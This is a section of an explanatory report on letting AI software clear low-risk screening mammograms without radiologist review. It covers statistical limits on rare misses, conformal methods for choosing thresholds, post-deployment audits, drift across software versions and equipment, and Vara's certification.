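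In a passage quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, Rajpurkar and Topol argued that keeping the roles of AI and radiologists separate should prevent both automation bias and the neglect of good predictions. A radiologist who never sees the AI's opinion cannot give it too much or too little weight. Rajpurkar and Topol did not present letting AI clear cases as ready for general use, and asked for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and what happens to patients. Rajpurkar has a financial interest, because he cofounded a company that develops radiology AI, Radiology Today reports.

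*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a review, points out that human and AI errors overlap only partly, so each can make up for the other's weaknesses. This is a good reason to divide tasks within a case, but it counts against letting software clear cases alone, because nobody can then catch its mistakes. In a small example from the French study, the software missed eight cancers, seven of them visible as masses. The human first readers missed relatively more of the subtle asymmetries, so a radiologist might well have seen some of the masses.

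### Better review, or none

If radiologists add little to low-risk cases, a programme loses little by letting a machine clear them without human review. Someone who wants a person to look at every case can reply that the programme should improve a poor review instead of dropping it. Which position is right depends on how much the review could improve.

The table shows the results of four combinations of s and f for the 64,580 mammograms that the invented system clears. The last column adds the radiologist's time, with a reading again assumed to be a fiftieth as bad as a needless recall.

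| Cancers caught (s) | Healthy women recalled (f) | Cancers found | Needless recalls per cancer found | With reading time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 63% | 7% | 22 | 205 | 260 |
| 38% | 5.5% | 13 | 265 | 360 |
| 15% | 1.2% | 5 | 150 | 390 |
| 63% | 1.2% | 22 | 35 | 95 |

The first row uses the rates from the Mirai study and the second those from the French study. The 1.2% is the rate at which PRAIM's radiologists recalled healthy women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal. If a missed cancer is as bad as 162 needless recalls, only the review in the last row catches enough cancers to justify its needless recalls. To match it, a radiologist would have to catch most of the visible cancers while recalling very few healthy women, and none of these studies found readers who did both. Reading more anxiously would not be enough if it caught more cancers only by recalling more women.

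Some changes might bring a review closer to that. A programme could show radiologists the software's result only after they have recorded their own opinion. MASAI, which kept one reader on low-risk mammograms, did part of this. Conti and colleagues report that its radiologists looked at each examination first without the software's marks and then with them. A programme could also mix low-risk mammograms with the others, so that radiologists do not know when they are reading one from a group with almost no cancer. But then they cannot read the low-risk mammograms any faster, so the programme saves no time on them.

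It may be better to concentrate human review just below the clearing threshold, where readers add most because there are more cancers and more of them are visible. In the Norwegian data, radiologists caught only 6% of the cancers in the half of examinations with the lowest scores, but 23% of those between the 50th and 70th percentiles and 30% of those between the 70th and 80th. If a programme's managers doubt the threshold, they could therefore clear the safest half and have radiologists read the next group without seeing the scores. The societies that want a person to look at every case would still object. To show that the safest half also needs a reader, they would need evidence that a better review could find far more cancers there than the Norwegian radiologists did.

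## Whether rare misses can be measured before deployment

A programme that plans to clear its lowest-risk mammograms without human review has to know how many cancers they contain. The Norwegian researchers could count these cancers because they had a million examinations and knew which women later received a diagnosis. A hospital that tests software on a few thousand of its own mammograms may well find no missed cancers even if the software would miss some in wider use.

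### What zero misses can show

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and puts low-risk patients on ordinary wards instead. None of the first 100 such patients has a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but it could still be well above zero.

The same problem arises with misses. Suppose software misses a fraction p of the cases it clears. The chance that n cleared cases contain no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, since any higher rate would make such a clean result even less likely:

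(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with an operation, and give it for n above 30. For the 100 ward patients, the limit is 3%. To show that a miss rate is below 1 in 2,000, a study needs about 6,000 cleared cases with known outcomes and not one miss. (A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n and the study would need 7,400.)

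The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when a test finds no misses, because the width depends on the observed rate and comes out as zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that such approximate methods do not work at zero and that studies without adverse events often report no interval.

Good software can easily fail a test that allows no misses. If its true miss rate is 1 in 4,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 6,000 cases without a miss. Even at 1 in 20,000, it would fail about a quarter of the time.

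A study that finds a few misses can calculate an exact limit from the binomial distribution. With k misses in n cleared cases, the upper limit is the rate b at which k or fewer misses would occur 5% of the time:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

Suppose a study finds three misses in 6,000 cleared cases, or 1 in 2,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a study of this size would still find three or fewer misses 15% of the time. That chance falls to 5% at a true rate of about 1 in 770, which is the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. The study therefore cannot exclude a miss rate as high as 1 in 770, more than twice the rate it observed.

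To show a rate below 1 in 2,000, the study has to grow with each miss it finds:

| Misses found | Cleared cases needed | Observed miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 3 | 15,500 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 10 | 33,900 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 30 | 81,400 | 1 in 2,700 |

The invented system clears 65% of cases, so the smallest of these studies would need about 9,300 women and the largest about 126,000. Even with nearly 20,000 cleared examinations, AITIC's interval extended to 1 in 1,000. The Norwegian archive was large enough to place its rate between about 1 in 1,050 and 1 in 910.

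An upper limit is deliberately cautious, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this caution can be counterproductive when someone uses the limit in a later decision. In the cost-based clearing rule, for example, the expected harm of clearing depends on the average probability of a miss, not the highest plausible one. After 6,000 cases without a miss, the upper limit is 1 in 2,000, but a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely gives an average of 1 in 6,000. Another conventional starting point gives 1 in 12,000, so assumptions meant to be neutral can produce estimates that differ by a factor of two.

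The paper recommends starting from real information instead. A hospital testing Transpara could start from AITIC's 11 misses in 19,917. If it then cleared 6,000 of its own cases without a miss, the combined estimate would be 11 in 25,917, or about 1 in 2,400. Combining the results this way is reasonable only if the hospital's patients and equipment resemble those in Córdoba.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

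These limits apply to a threshold fixed before the test. If a developer tries many thresholds on the same cases and keeps the one with the best result, that threshold will probably look safer than it is.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives an algorithm for choosing how confident a classifier must be for its answer to be accepted. The user sets a maximum error rate, instead of the costs that Chow's rule requires. The algorithm ranks the test cases by the classifier's confidence and searches for the lowest threshold that meets this maximum. At each step, it calculates an exact upper confidence limit on the error rate among the accepted cases. It divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among the steps, so that the chance of any limit being wrong stays below δ. The error rate among accepted cases will then be below the maximum with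 probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the test cases are independent draws from the population in which the classifier will work.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold and a δ of 0.1%. With the maximum error rate set at 1%, the classifier accepted 78.6% of a separate set of test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With it set at 2%, the classifier accepted 84.7% and got 1.49% of those wrong.

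When the method is used for clearing, the accepted cases are the cleared ones and the error rate is their miss rate. Searching for a threshold takes more data than testing one. With 17,700 mammograms, the search has 15 steps, and splitting a δ of 5% evenly among them leaves 0.33% for each. If no misses are found among n cleared cases, the upper limit on the miss rate is then 5.7/n instead of 3/n. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 2,000 therefore takes about 11,400 cleared cases with no misses, instead of 6,000.

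### Conformal prediction from scratch

Conformal prediction starts from rankings instead of error rates. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Conformal Risk Control*, 2022).

Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases with known outcomes, called calibration cases. It scores each by how badly the software's prediction fits the truth. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the correct answer, so a cancer that the software rated at 10% scores 0.9. If a new patient's case is *exchangeable* with the other 99, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, her score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the ten highest is therefore 10%. So if the hospital sets a cutoff at the 90th smallest of its 99 scores, the new patient's score has at most a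 10% chance of exceeding it.

The hospital cannot know the new patient's true score without knowing whether she has cancer, so it calculates a score for each possible answer and keeps the answers whose scores are within the cutoff. These answers form a *prediction set*, which includes the true answer at least 90% of the time. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

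Suppose the cutoff is 0.6 and the software gives a patient a 10% probability of cancer. "Negative" scores 0.1 and stays in the set, while "positive" scores 0.9 and is removed. A hospital could clear her, because only "negative" remains. If the probability were 50%, both answers would score 0.5 and stay, so a person should look at the case.

The 90% is an average over all patients, healthy and sick, and over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. It is neither an NPV nor an estimate of the share of cancers the software will catch.

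#### Conformal triage

In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024) target NPV directly instead of using prediction sets. Their method sorts patients into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups. It uses exact binomial limits to choose a cutoff at which the low-risk group should reach the required NPV with high probability, provided the calibration scans are representative of future patients.

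One method for meeting a chosen negative predictive value (NPV) was tested on software that detects bleeding and other major abnormalities in head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. It was calibrated on 3,000 scans and evaluated on about 6,100 others from the same set. With an NPV target of 95%, three versions of the method reached between 94.2% and 96.3%, and two of them fell slightly short of the target. In one version, raising the target to 97% increased the share of scans left undecided from 19% to 65%. A target of 97% still allows one miss in 33 cleared cases, far more than would be acceptable in breast screening.

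#### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended conformal prediction from simple errors to other kinds of loss. Let λ be how cautious the system is, with a higher λ sending more cases to a person, and let R(λ) be the average loss on n calibration cases. The method picks the smallest λ for which:

[n × R(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest possible loss. The formula adds one imaginary case with loss B to the n real ones. If the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α, the expected loss on the next case is also at most α.

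The guarantee's meaning depends on which cases the hospital uses for calibration. Suppose the loss is 1 when the system clears a woman who has cancer and 0 otherwise. If the hospital calibrates on all women, α limits misses as a share of everyone screened, the same denominator that made the miss rate in the UK chest X-ray trial look so low. If it calibrates only on women with cancer, α limits the share of cancers cleared, which guarantees a minimum sensitivity.

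The miss rate among cleared cases is hard to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. If software clears 10,000 cases with one miss, and a stricter threshold clears only 1,000 cases including the same miss, the rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum possible loss.

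If a loss sometimes rises with caution, one fix is to replace each case's loss with its highest value at the same or any stricter threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with correcting only the average loss, which is less conservative but has a guarantee only as the number of cases approaches infinity. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. A loss that never rises with caution makes the choice of threshold stable, and that stability is enough to control the loss. Researchers can therefore look for other stable methods.

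A guarantee about the expected loss is also weaker than one that holds with high probability. In one experiment, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues calibrated software that outlines bowel polyps so that it would miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%. A hospital that calibrates only once could therefore get an average above 10%.

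| Method | Guarantee | Cases it covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective classification | Error rate below a maximum, with high probability | Accepted cases | Independent draws from one population |
| Conformal prediction | Set includes the truth at least 1 − α of the time, on average | All cases | Exchangeable cases |
| Conformal triage | NPV reaches a target, with high probability | Cleared cases | Representative calibration cases |
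| Conformal risk control | Expected loss at most α | The population used for calibration | Exchangeable cases, and a loss that never rises with caution |

### An audit of prediction sets used for clearing

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) examined what happens when a hospital clears every patient whose prediction set contains only "negative". It did not cover the NPV method that Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues proposed.

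They first show how little an overall guarantee protects people who have the condition. Let π be the prevalence and C the share of true cases whose prediction set includes "positive". Overall coverage, the share of all patients whose set includes the truth, is at least 1 − α. It is also the average of the coverage in the two groups, and coverage of people without the condition cannot exceed 100%:

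1 − α ≤ π × C + (1 − π) × 1

Rearranging gives:

C ≥ 1 − α/π

With an α of 10% and a prevalence of 22.8%, the sets are guaranteed to cover only 56% of true cases, because all the permitted errors could fall on sick patients. This guaranteed minimum is 1 − α/π, where π is the prevalence. At the 0.7% prevalence of breast screening it is negative, so software could clear every patient with cancer and still meet its 90% guarantee. Guaranteeing coverage of 95% of cancers in this way would require an α of 0.035%.

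#### Results for lung cancer patients

Li and colleagues then tested two models for predicting death within 24 months in patients who already had lung cancer. One model used clinical information and the other used features of the scans. The training group had 420 patients, of whom 60% died in that time. The test group had 123 patients with complete data, of whom 28 (22.8%) died.

Because deaths were rarer in the test group, a hospital would need to lower the predicted risks. Li and colleagues used 31 patients to estimate this correction, another 31 to set the conformal cutoffs and the remaining 61 to count the errors, so that no patient's outcome served two purposes. They repeated the random split 200 times. The pooled rule used one cutoff for everyone, while the classwise rule set separate cutoffs from the patients who died and those who survived. With α at 10%, the averages were:

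| Model and rule | Patients sent to a person | Share of deaths cleared | Death rate among cleared patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinical, pooled, uncorrected | 100% | 0% | none cleared |
| Clinical, pooled, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
| Clinical, classwise | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Scan features, pooled, uncorrected | 47.8% | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| Scan features, pooled, corrected | 47.8% | 41.0% | 16.9% |
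| Scan features, classwise | 98.0% | 1.9% | 16.8% |

With the correction, the rule for the clinical model cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die, and at least 77% of them in the worst twentieth of the splits, even though overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. The correction also cut the number of patients needing review by more than half. Survivors outnumbered deaths by more than three to one, so they largely determined the single cutoff. The correction moved many patients below that cutoff, including some who died.

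The 39% figure comes from weak models and 200 splits of the same 123 patients, so it does not predict how mammography software would perform. The corrected clinical rule cleared 57.5% of patients, and clearing the same number at random would have included, on average, 57.5% of the deaths. A better model would have cleared fewer of the patients who died at the same α. The bound of 1 − α/π matters more for other uses because it does not depend on the model.

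### How many true cases calibration needs

Calibrating on each group separately gives true cases their own guarantee, but it needs enough of them. Suppose a hospital has n₁ calibration cases with cancer and clears only patients whose scores are lower than those of all n₁. The next woman with cancer is equally likely to take any of n₁ + 1 ranks, so her chance of having the lowest score, and being cleared, is 1/(n₁ + 1). No rule that clears anyone on the basis of these ranks can guarantee a smaller chance. To keep it at α or less, the hospital needs:

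n₁ ≥ 1/α − 1

At the 10% level, the classwise rule needs at least nine true cases to set a cutoff. In the audit, calibration groups of 31 patients contained about seven deaths on average, and 77% of the groups had fewer than nine. With fewer than nine, the rule had no usable cutoff for deaths and sent every patient to human review.

Li and colleagues attribute the high review rate to this shortage, but it can only be part of the reason. When they enlarged the calibration group to 61 patients, the group had too few deaths only 1% of the time, yet the rule still sent 85% of patients for human review. The model's weakness probably explains much of the rest.

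In breast screening, the required numbers grow quickly:

| Largest share of cancers cleared (α) | Cancers needed, average guarantee | Women at 0.7% prevalence | Cancers needed for 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | 1,300 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 2,700 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 14,100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 143,000 | 2,995 |

The last column is stricter because the average guarantee lets lucky calibration samples offset unlucky ones. If a hospital set its threshold just below the lowest score among 19 cancers, the software would have a 38% chance of clearing more than 5% of future cancers. With 59 cancers, that chance falls to 5%. These are also the minimum numbers of cancers needed. A threshold below every known cancer's score may clear very few mammograms, so a hospital that wants to clear more needs a larger sample in which it can accept some misses.

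The hospital can take the cancers it needs for calibration from an archive instead of screening 143,000 women itself. The Norwegian study had 7,789 cancers, including interval cancers. But if the software had cleared the half of the examinations with the lowest scores, it would have cleared 4.7% of those cancers. With that software, a hospital that allowed only 0.1% of cancers to be cleared could clear few examinations, however many cancers it had for calibration.

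### When the cases change

All these guarantees require the calibration cases to resemble later cases. If a new scanner makes tumours look fainter and the software gives them lower scores, the probability that the next cancer scores below every cancer in the calibration sample rises above 1/(n₁ + 1), and the ranking argument no longer holds.

If cancers become more common but look the same, the software still clears the same share of them, so a guarantee of sensitivity holds. But cancers then make up a larger share of the cleared cases, so a guarantee of NPV no longer holds.

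A guarantee can also fail when the quality of the labels changes. Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues calibrated their head CT software on labels taken from radiology reports, then tested it on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had examined carefully. The NPV target was 95%, but the three versions of the software reached only 87.3%, 89.3% and 94.2%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to abnormalities missed in the reports, which left too many apparent negatives in the calibration data. A hospital that calibrates on its own routine reports could make the same mistake without noticing.

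Statistical corrections for changed populations also rely on assumptions. One method that Li and colleagues tested assumes that only the proportion of patients with the condition has changed, and that patients with and without it each look as they did before. The method cleared no patients when applied to the clinical model. With the scan-features model, it sent only 8% of patients for human review and cleared 84.5% of those who died.

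Other recent work focuses on the cases a system acts on. *Act or Defer* presents a method that limits the error rate among patients selected for immediate action and leaves the others for further assessment. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works for a legal AI company, applied classwise calibration and exact binomial limits to 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where software predicted whether the court had found a violation. The tuned system was 96.8% accurate on the cases it decided, and its unreviewed errors were 0.5% of all cases, which implies that it decided only about 16% of cases and sent the rest to a person. These methods help a user choose which errors to limit, but they still need calibration cases similar to those the system will handle.

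### What a study before deployment can establish

A large archive can give a precise average miss rate and help a programme choose its threshold, but misses among the cases just below the threshold need to be counted separately. To show that the riskiest tenth of cleared mammograms has a miss rate below 1 in 1,700, a study needs about 5,100 mammograms from that tenth with no misses, which means about 51,000 cleared mammograms in all. National archives are large enough for this, but most hospital archives are not.

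A hospital can still use a smaller local study to check whether the software fails badly on its own patients. Among 6,000 cleared mammograms, the invented system should have about three misses. If its sensitivity at that hospital were 80% instead of 95%, it would have about 13. A hospital that rejected the software after eight or more misses would reject a system with 95% sensitivity about 2% of the time and accept one with 80% sensitivity about 5% of the time. The study would need outcomes for roughly 9,300 women, which is feasible for a screening programme. It could not reliably distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 1,800 from one of 1 in 1,200.

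Neither kind of study can include the patients who arrive after deployment, so someone has to keep checking that they resemble the patients studied. The delay before outcomes are known makes this harder. If a hospital tests the software silently and then waits two years for interval cancers to appear, the manufacturer may by then have replaced the version the hospital tested.

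## Whether misses can be found after deployment

When two radiologists read every mammogram, one often sees what the other overlooked, so screening staff find some mistakes during routine reading. If an automated system clears a mammogram and no radiologist checks it, staff find a miss only months or years later.

Suppose an update doubles the invented system's misses, from 35 to 70 in every 100,000 mammograms. Radiologists receive slightly fewer mammograms, which managers may welcome. At the end of the month, the programme calculates an NPV of 100% because none of the women it has just cleared has yet been diagnosed with cancer. The only warning sign is that radiologists find fewer cancers. If they catch 90% of the cancers in the mammograms they receive, detection falls from 6.0 to 5.7 per 1,000 women screened. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, chance alone produces a fall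 of that size about one year in ten.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. One of their examples is bail, where the court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Judges also notice things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so jailed and released defendants may differ even when their records look the same.

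A method called contraction relies on some judges being more lenient than others although all of them receive similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%. Researchers take the people whom the lenient judge released and let an algorithm pick more of them to jail, until only 80% of her defendants remain free. They then compare the crimes or missed court dates of those 80% with the stricter judge's results. Everyone in the comparison was actually released, so their outcomes are known. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this approach on New York City data and estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

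The method does not transfer directly to clearing. If every clinic uses the same software with the same threshold, no clinic reads the mammograms below it, so there is no equivalent of the lenient judge. The programme has to obtain the missing outcomes by sending some cleared mammograms to a radiologist. It also has to keep the unread ones out of any data used to retrain the software, because otherwise the software's misses would be included as examples of normal breasts.

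### Random audits

In a *random audit*, radiologists read a random sample of the cleared cases. In the invented example, a 5% audit covers 3,229 mammograms and takes about 35 hours at the 39 seconds per examination seen in PRAIM. On average, 1.75 of those mammograms show cancer, and 3.5 would if the number of missed cancers doubled.

Suppose the programme screens 100,000 women a year and stops using the software to clear cases if auditors find five or more missed cancers in a year. While the software works normally, auditors would reach that limit by chance about once in 30 years. If the software's miss rate doubled, they would reach it in only 27% of years, so the average wait would be nearly four years. In that time, the software would miss about 130 extra cancers. A limit of four cancers would shorten the wait to about two years, but would cause a false alarm one year in ten.

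To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the miss rate, with only a 5% chance of a false alarm, a programme needs to audit a sample that would normally contain about nine misses. If it audits 5% of cleared cases, it needs to screen 520,000 women to get that sample. A national programme that screens a million women a year would screen that many in six months, but a single site that screens 20,000 a year would need 26 years. Auditing 20% of cleared cases would cut these times to a quarter and still preserve most of the saved reading time.

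Large faults are easier to find. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 80%, a 5% audit sample would contain an average of seven cancers a year, and auditors would have an 83% chance of reaching the limit of five cancers within the first year.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every cancer. The earlier studies suggest that she would not:

| Share of cleared cancers that the auditor recognises | Cancers found per 100,000 women screened | Women screened before a doubling is likely to show |
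|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1.75 | 520,000 |
| 63% (Mirai study) | 1.1 | 820,000 |
| 15% (Norwegian study) | 0.26 | 3.5 million |

The auditor may do even worse if she knows that she is reading low-risk cases, so the programme should mix them into her ordinary work. It could also add some mammograms with known cancers and count how many she finds. If she finds 63 of 100, the programme can estimate that her audit overlooks about 37% of the software's real misses, provided the added cancers are as hard to see as those the software clears.

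A *cumulative sum* chart makes better use of small excesses than a yearly limit does. After each batch of audited cases, the programme updates a running total:

new total = old total + misses found − k (or zero, if the result is negative)

The value k lies between the number of misses normally expected and the number expected after the change the programme wants to detect. If those numbers are 1.75 and 3.5, a suitable k is about 2.5. If auditors then find 2, 4, 3 and 5 misses in four successive batches, the totals after each batch are 0, 1.5, 2 and 4.5. The programme raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. *AIM-CU* (2025), a statistical tool for monitoring medical AI, calculates the chart's settings from the false alarm rate that a hospital will accept.

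### Audits near the threshold

Auditors find more cancers if they concentrate on cases just below the clearing threshold. In the earlier example of 64,000 cleared mammograms, 60,000 have a risk of 1 in 5,000 and 4,000 have a risk of 1 in 500. A random audit of 3,200 would contain one cancer on average. An audit of the same size in which radiologists read 2,000 of the riskier mammograms and 1,200 of the safer ones would contain about four.

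To estimate the total number of misses, the programme has to scale up the results from each group:

estimated misses = sum over groups of (misses found × cases in group / cases audited)

Each cancer found in the riskier group counts as 2 in the estimate, and each one found in the safer group counts as 50. The true total is 20, but in about four audits out of five the safer group yields no cancer and the estimate is around 8. When it yields one, the estimate is around 58. The weighted audit finds four times as many cancers as a simple random audit but estimates the total less precisely, with a standard error of about 25 compared with 20.

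Auditing mainly the cleared cases with the highest scores is still the better way to check whether the threshold is too high, because that depends on the riskiest cleared cases. But if a fault made the software give very low scores to obvious cancers, an audit that included few low-scoring cases would take a long time to reveal it. A programme therefore also needs to audit some cases chosen at random from the whole range of scores.

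### Cancer registries

A programme can also check every cleared woman against a cancer registry. It can then count all 35 of the invented system's misses instead of 1.75, and would detect a doubling after about 26,000 women. But the cancers have to appear first, so a programme that screens women every two years has to wait two years for a complete count of interval cancers, plus the time the registry takes to record them. If misses doubled, there would be 70 extra in those two years.

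Radiologists would also have missed many of the cancers that appear. In the lowest-scoring 70% of the Norwegian archive, they found 107 of the 732 cancers. If an update doubled the 107 to 214 and left the rest unchanged, the total would rise by only 15%. Detecting a rise that small would take about 420,000 women and the same two-year wait. Radiologists can reread the women's earlier mammograms to judge which tumours were visible, but they would do so knowing that cancer was found later.

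Some misses don't reach the registry in time to be counted. A slow-growing cancer may cause no symptoms before the next screening, when the software may miss it again.

### Known cancers and score patterns

A faulty update is much easier to catch before installation. A programme can keep an archive of mammograms with proven cancers, hidden from the developer, and run each new version on it. In an archive of 500 cancers, the invented system would clear about 25. A version that missed twice as many would clear about 50, and the programme would know within hours. But unchanged software gives the same archived image the same score every time, so this test cannot reveal problems caused by new equipment or different patients.

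Scores on new mammograms can reveal some of those problems without anyone knowing who has cancer. At a site that screens 400 women a week, chance typically moves the share of cases cleared by two or three percentage points, so a jump of ten points would stand out in the first week. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, the developer's own account, describes a silent test of this kind in the NHS. The software analysed 9,266 cases at two services over about two months, and the researchers found that current images differed from the historical ones used in training. At a prevalence of 0.7%, those cases would include about 65 cancers, far too few to measure misses precisely.

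Monitoring score patterns does not reveal a fault that affects only cancers, because cancers are such a small share of cases. If the invented system's sensitivity fell from 95% to 80%, it would clear 64.7% of cases instead of 64.6%.

### What makes performance change

Engineers call a change in a system's performance after deployment *drift*. New software, new equipment and different patients can all cause it.

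#### Two versions of the same software

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. Version 1.7 is the one that MASAI used, and version 2.1 became available in December 2024. Nobody cleared any of these mammograms, but the results show what the cutoff from the Córdoba trial, a score of 1 to 7, would have cleared:

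| Examinations scored 1 to 7 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number | 80,136 | 80,483 |
| Cancers radiologists found at screening | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers | 61 | 67 |
| All cancers | 93 (1 in 860) | 77 (1 in 1,050) |
| NPV | 99.88% | 99.90% |

Version 1.7 gave low scores to 32 cancers that radiologists had found. The update to version 2.1 moved more than two thirds of these out of the low range and gave 16 of them the highest score, 10. Yet Larsen and colleagues report an NPV of 99.9% for both versions. A programme that tracked only NPV would have missed this large improvement, and it could miss an equally large deterioration.

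Counting cancers after the update would not have helped much either. If each version had cleared about 80,000 mammograms from different women, chance could easily have explained a difference between 93 and 77 cancers. The improvement is clear because both versions scored the same mammograms, which is why an archive is worth keeping.

Some individual results got worse with the newer version. Eleven cancers found at screening scored 10 with version 1.7 but lower with version 2.1, and both radiologists had given three of these at least an intermediate level of suspicion. Among interval cancers, 24 dropped from a score of 10 and 23 rose to it. A better average therefore doesn't guarantee that a new version catches everything the old one caught. All the images came from one manufacturer's machines, so the comparison may turn out differently on others.

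#### New equipment

Upgrading a mammography machine's software can change an AI system's results even when the AI stays the same. In a screening service in north-east Scotland, one such upgrade roughly tripled the share of women whom a commercial AI system would have recalled. The monthly figure rose from 8–13% to 24–39%. The service needed separate thresholds for the old and new machine software.

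When a clearing system's scores rise, more mammograms go to radiologists, which wastes their time but is otherwise fairly safe. An upgrade that lowered scores would be dangerous because radiologists would review fewer mammograms, and managers might at first take the lighter workload as good news.

#### Women with earlier breast surgery

Scars and the small metal clips that doctors leave in the breast after a biopsy can resemble cancer or hide it. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, compared 24,427 women screened at Johns Hopkins after it introduced Transpara. The software rated each mammogram as low, intermediate or elevated risk:

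| | Neither surgery nor clip | Earlier surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mammograms | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| Rated low risk | 63.9% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| Healthy women rated elevated | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Cancers rated low risk | 13 of 164 | 2 of 21 | 2 of 20 |

Ambinder and colleagues conclude that sensitivity was preserved in women with surgery or clips. The percentages are similar, but each group had only about 20 cancers, so the software could be rating as many as 30% of such cancers low risk. According to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools Comparative Tables*, AI performs poorly in women who have had breast-conserving treatment for cancer. Both findings may be right, because the surgery group at Johns Hopkins also included women with implants, breast reductions and lifts.

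The table also shows that a change in the mix of patients can change the share of cases cleared, even when the software is working properly. If a clinic started seeing more women with previous surgery, the software would rate fewer mammograms as low risk. A monitoring system that tracked only the scores might then set off an alarm even though sensitivity had not changed.

### The first certificate for clearing mammograms

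On 2 September 2026, Vara announced European certification for software that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist, and described the certificate as the first of its kind in the world. The software may clear examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read all the others. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the certificate covers organised screening only, so the software may not clear mammograms of women who have symptoms. The product is a Class IIb device, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk.

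Vara attributes the certificate largely to a monitoring system it calls ATMON. All public information about how ATMON works comes from the company. According to Vara, ATMON sets each site's operating point, meaning the clearing threshold, and then tracks changes in mammography equipment, the state of the computer system, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these signals leaves its defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

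The design covers the right kinds of change, and an automatic return to full reading is safer than an alarm that a busy manager can ignore. But daily signals at one site can reveal little about misses. A site that screens 80 women a day sees about one cancer every two days, so its daily figures must mostly concern scores, recalls and equipment. A whole programme would have to screen about 370,000 women before a doubling of the invented system's misses showed reliably in the detection rate, even if nothing else affected that rate.

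An early result from Vara's own monitoring has the same limitation. Byng, Bunk and colleagues (2022), several of them at Vara, compared examinations that radiologists read with and without the company's AI. The odds of finding cancer were 1.11 times as high with AI (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.31), which is compatible with a small loss or a large gain. Radiologists read all the examinations in the AI group, so the study did not test letting AI clear examinations without human review.

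#### What Vara has and has not published

PRAIM reports how many mammograms an earlier version of the software would have cleared and how many cancers they contained. Vara's announcements of the new product do not give the share of mammograms cleared, the miss rate among cleared cases, how a site's threshold is chosen, which limits trigger a return to full reading, or how long that return takes. Elsewhere, the company claims to monitor "six clinical safety dimensions" but does not name them. In an introduction to its newsletter, Vara wrote that most of what it learns from running its software, including what happens when a site installs new equipment, "stays inside the company". It started the newsletter to share some of this.

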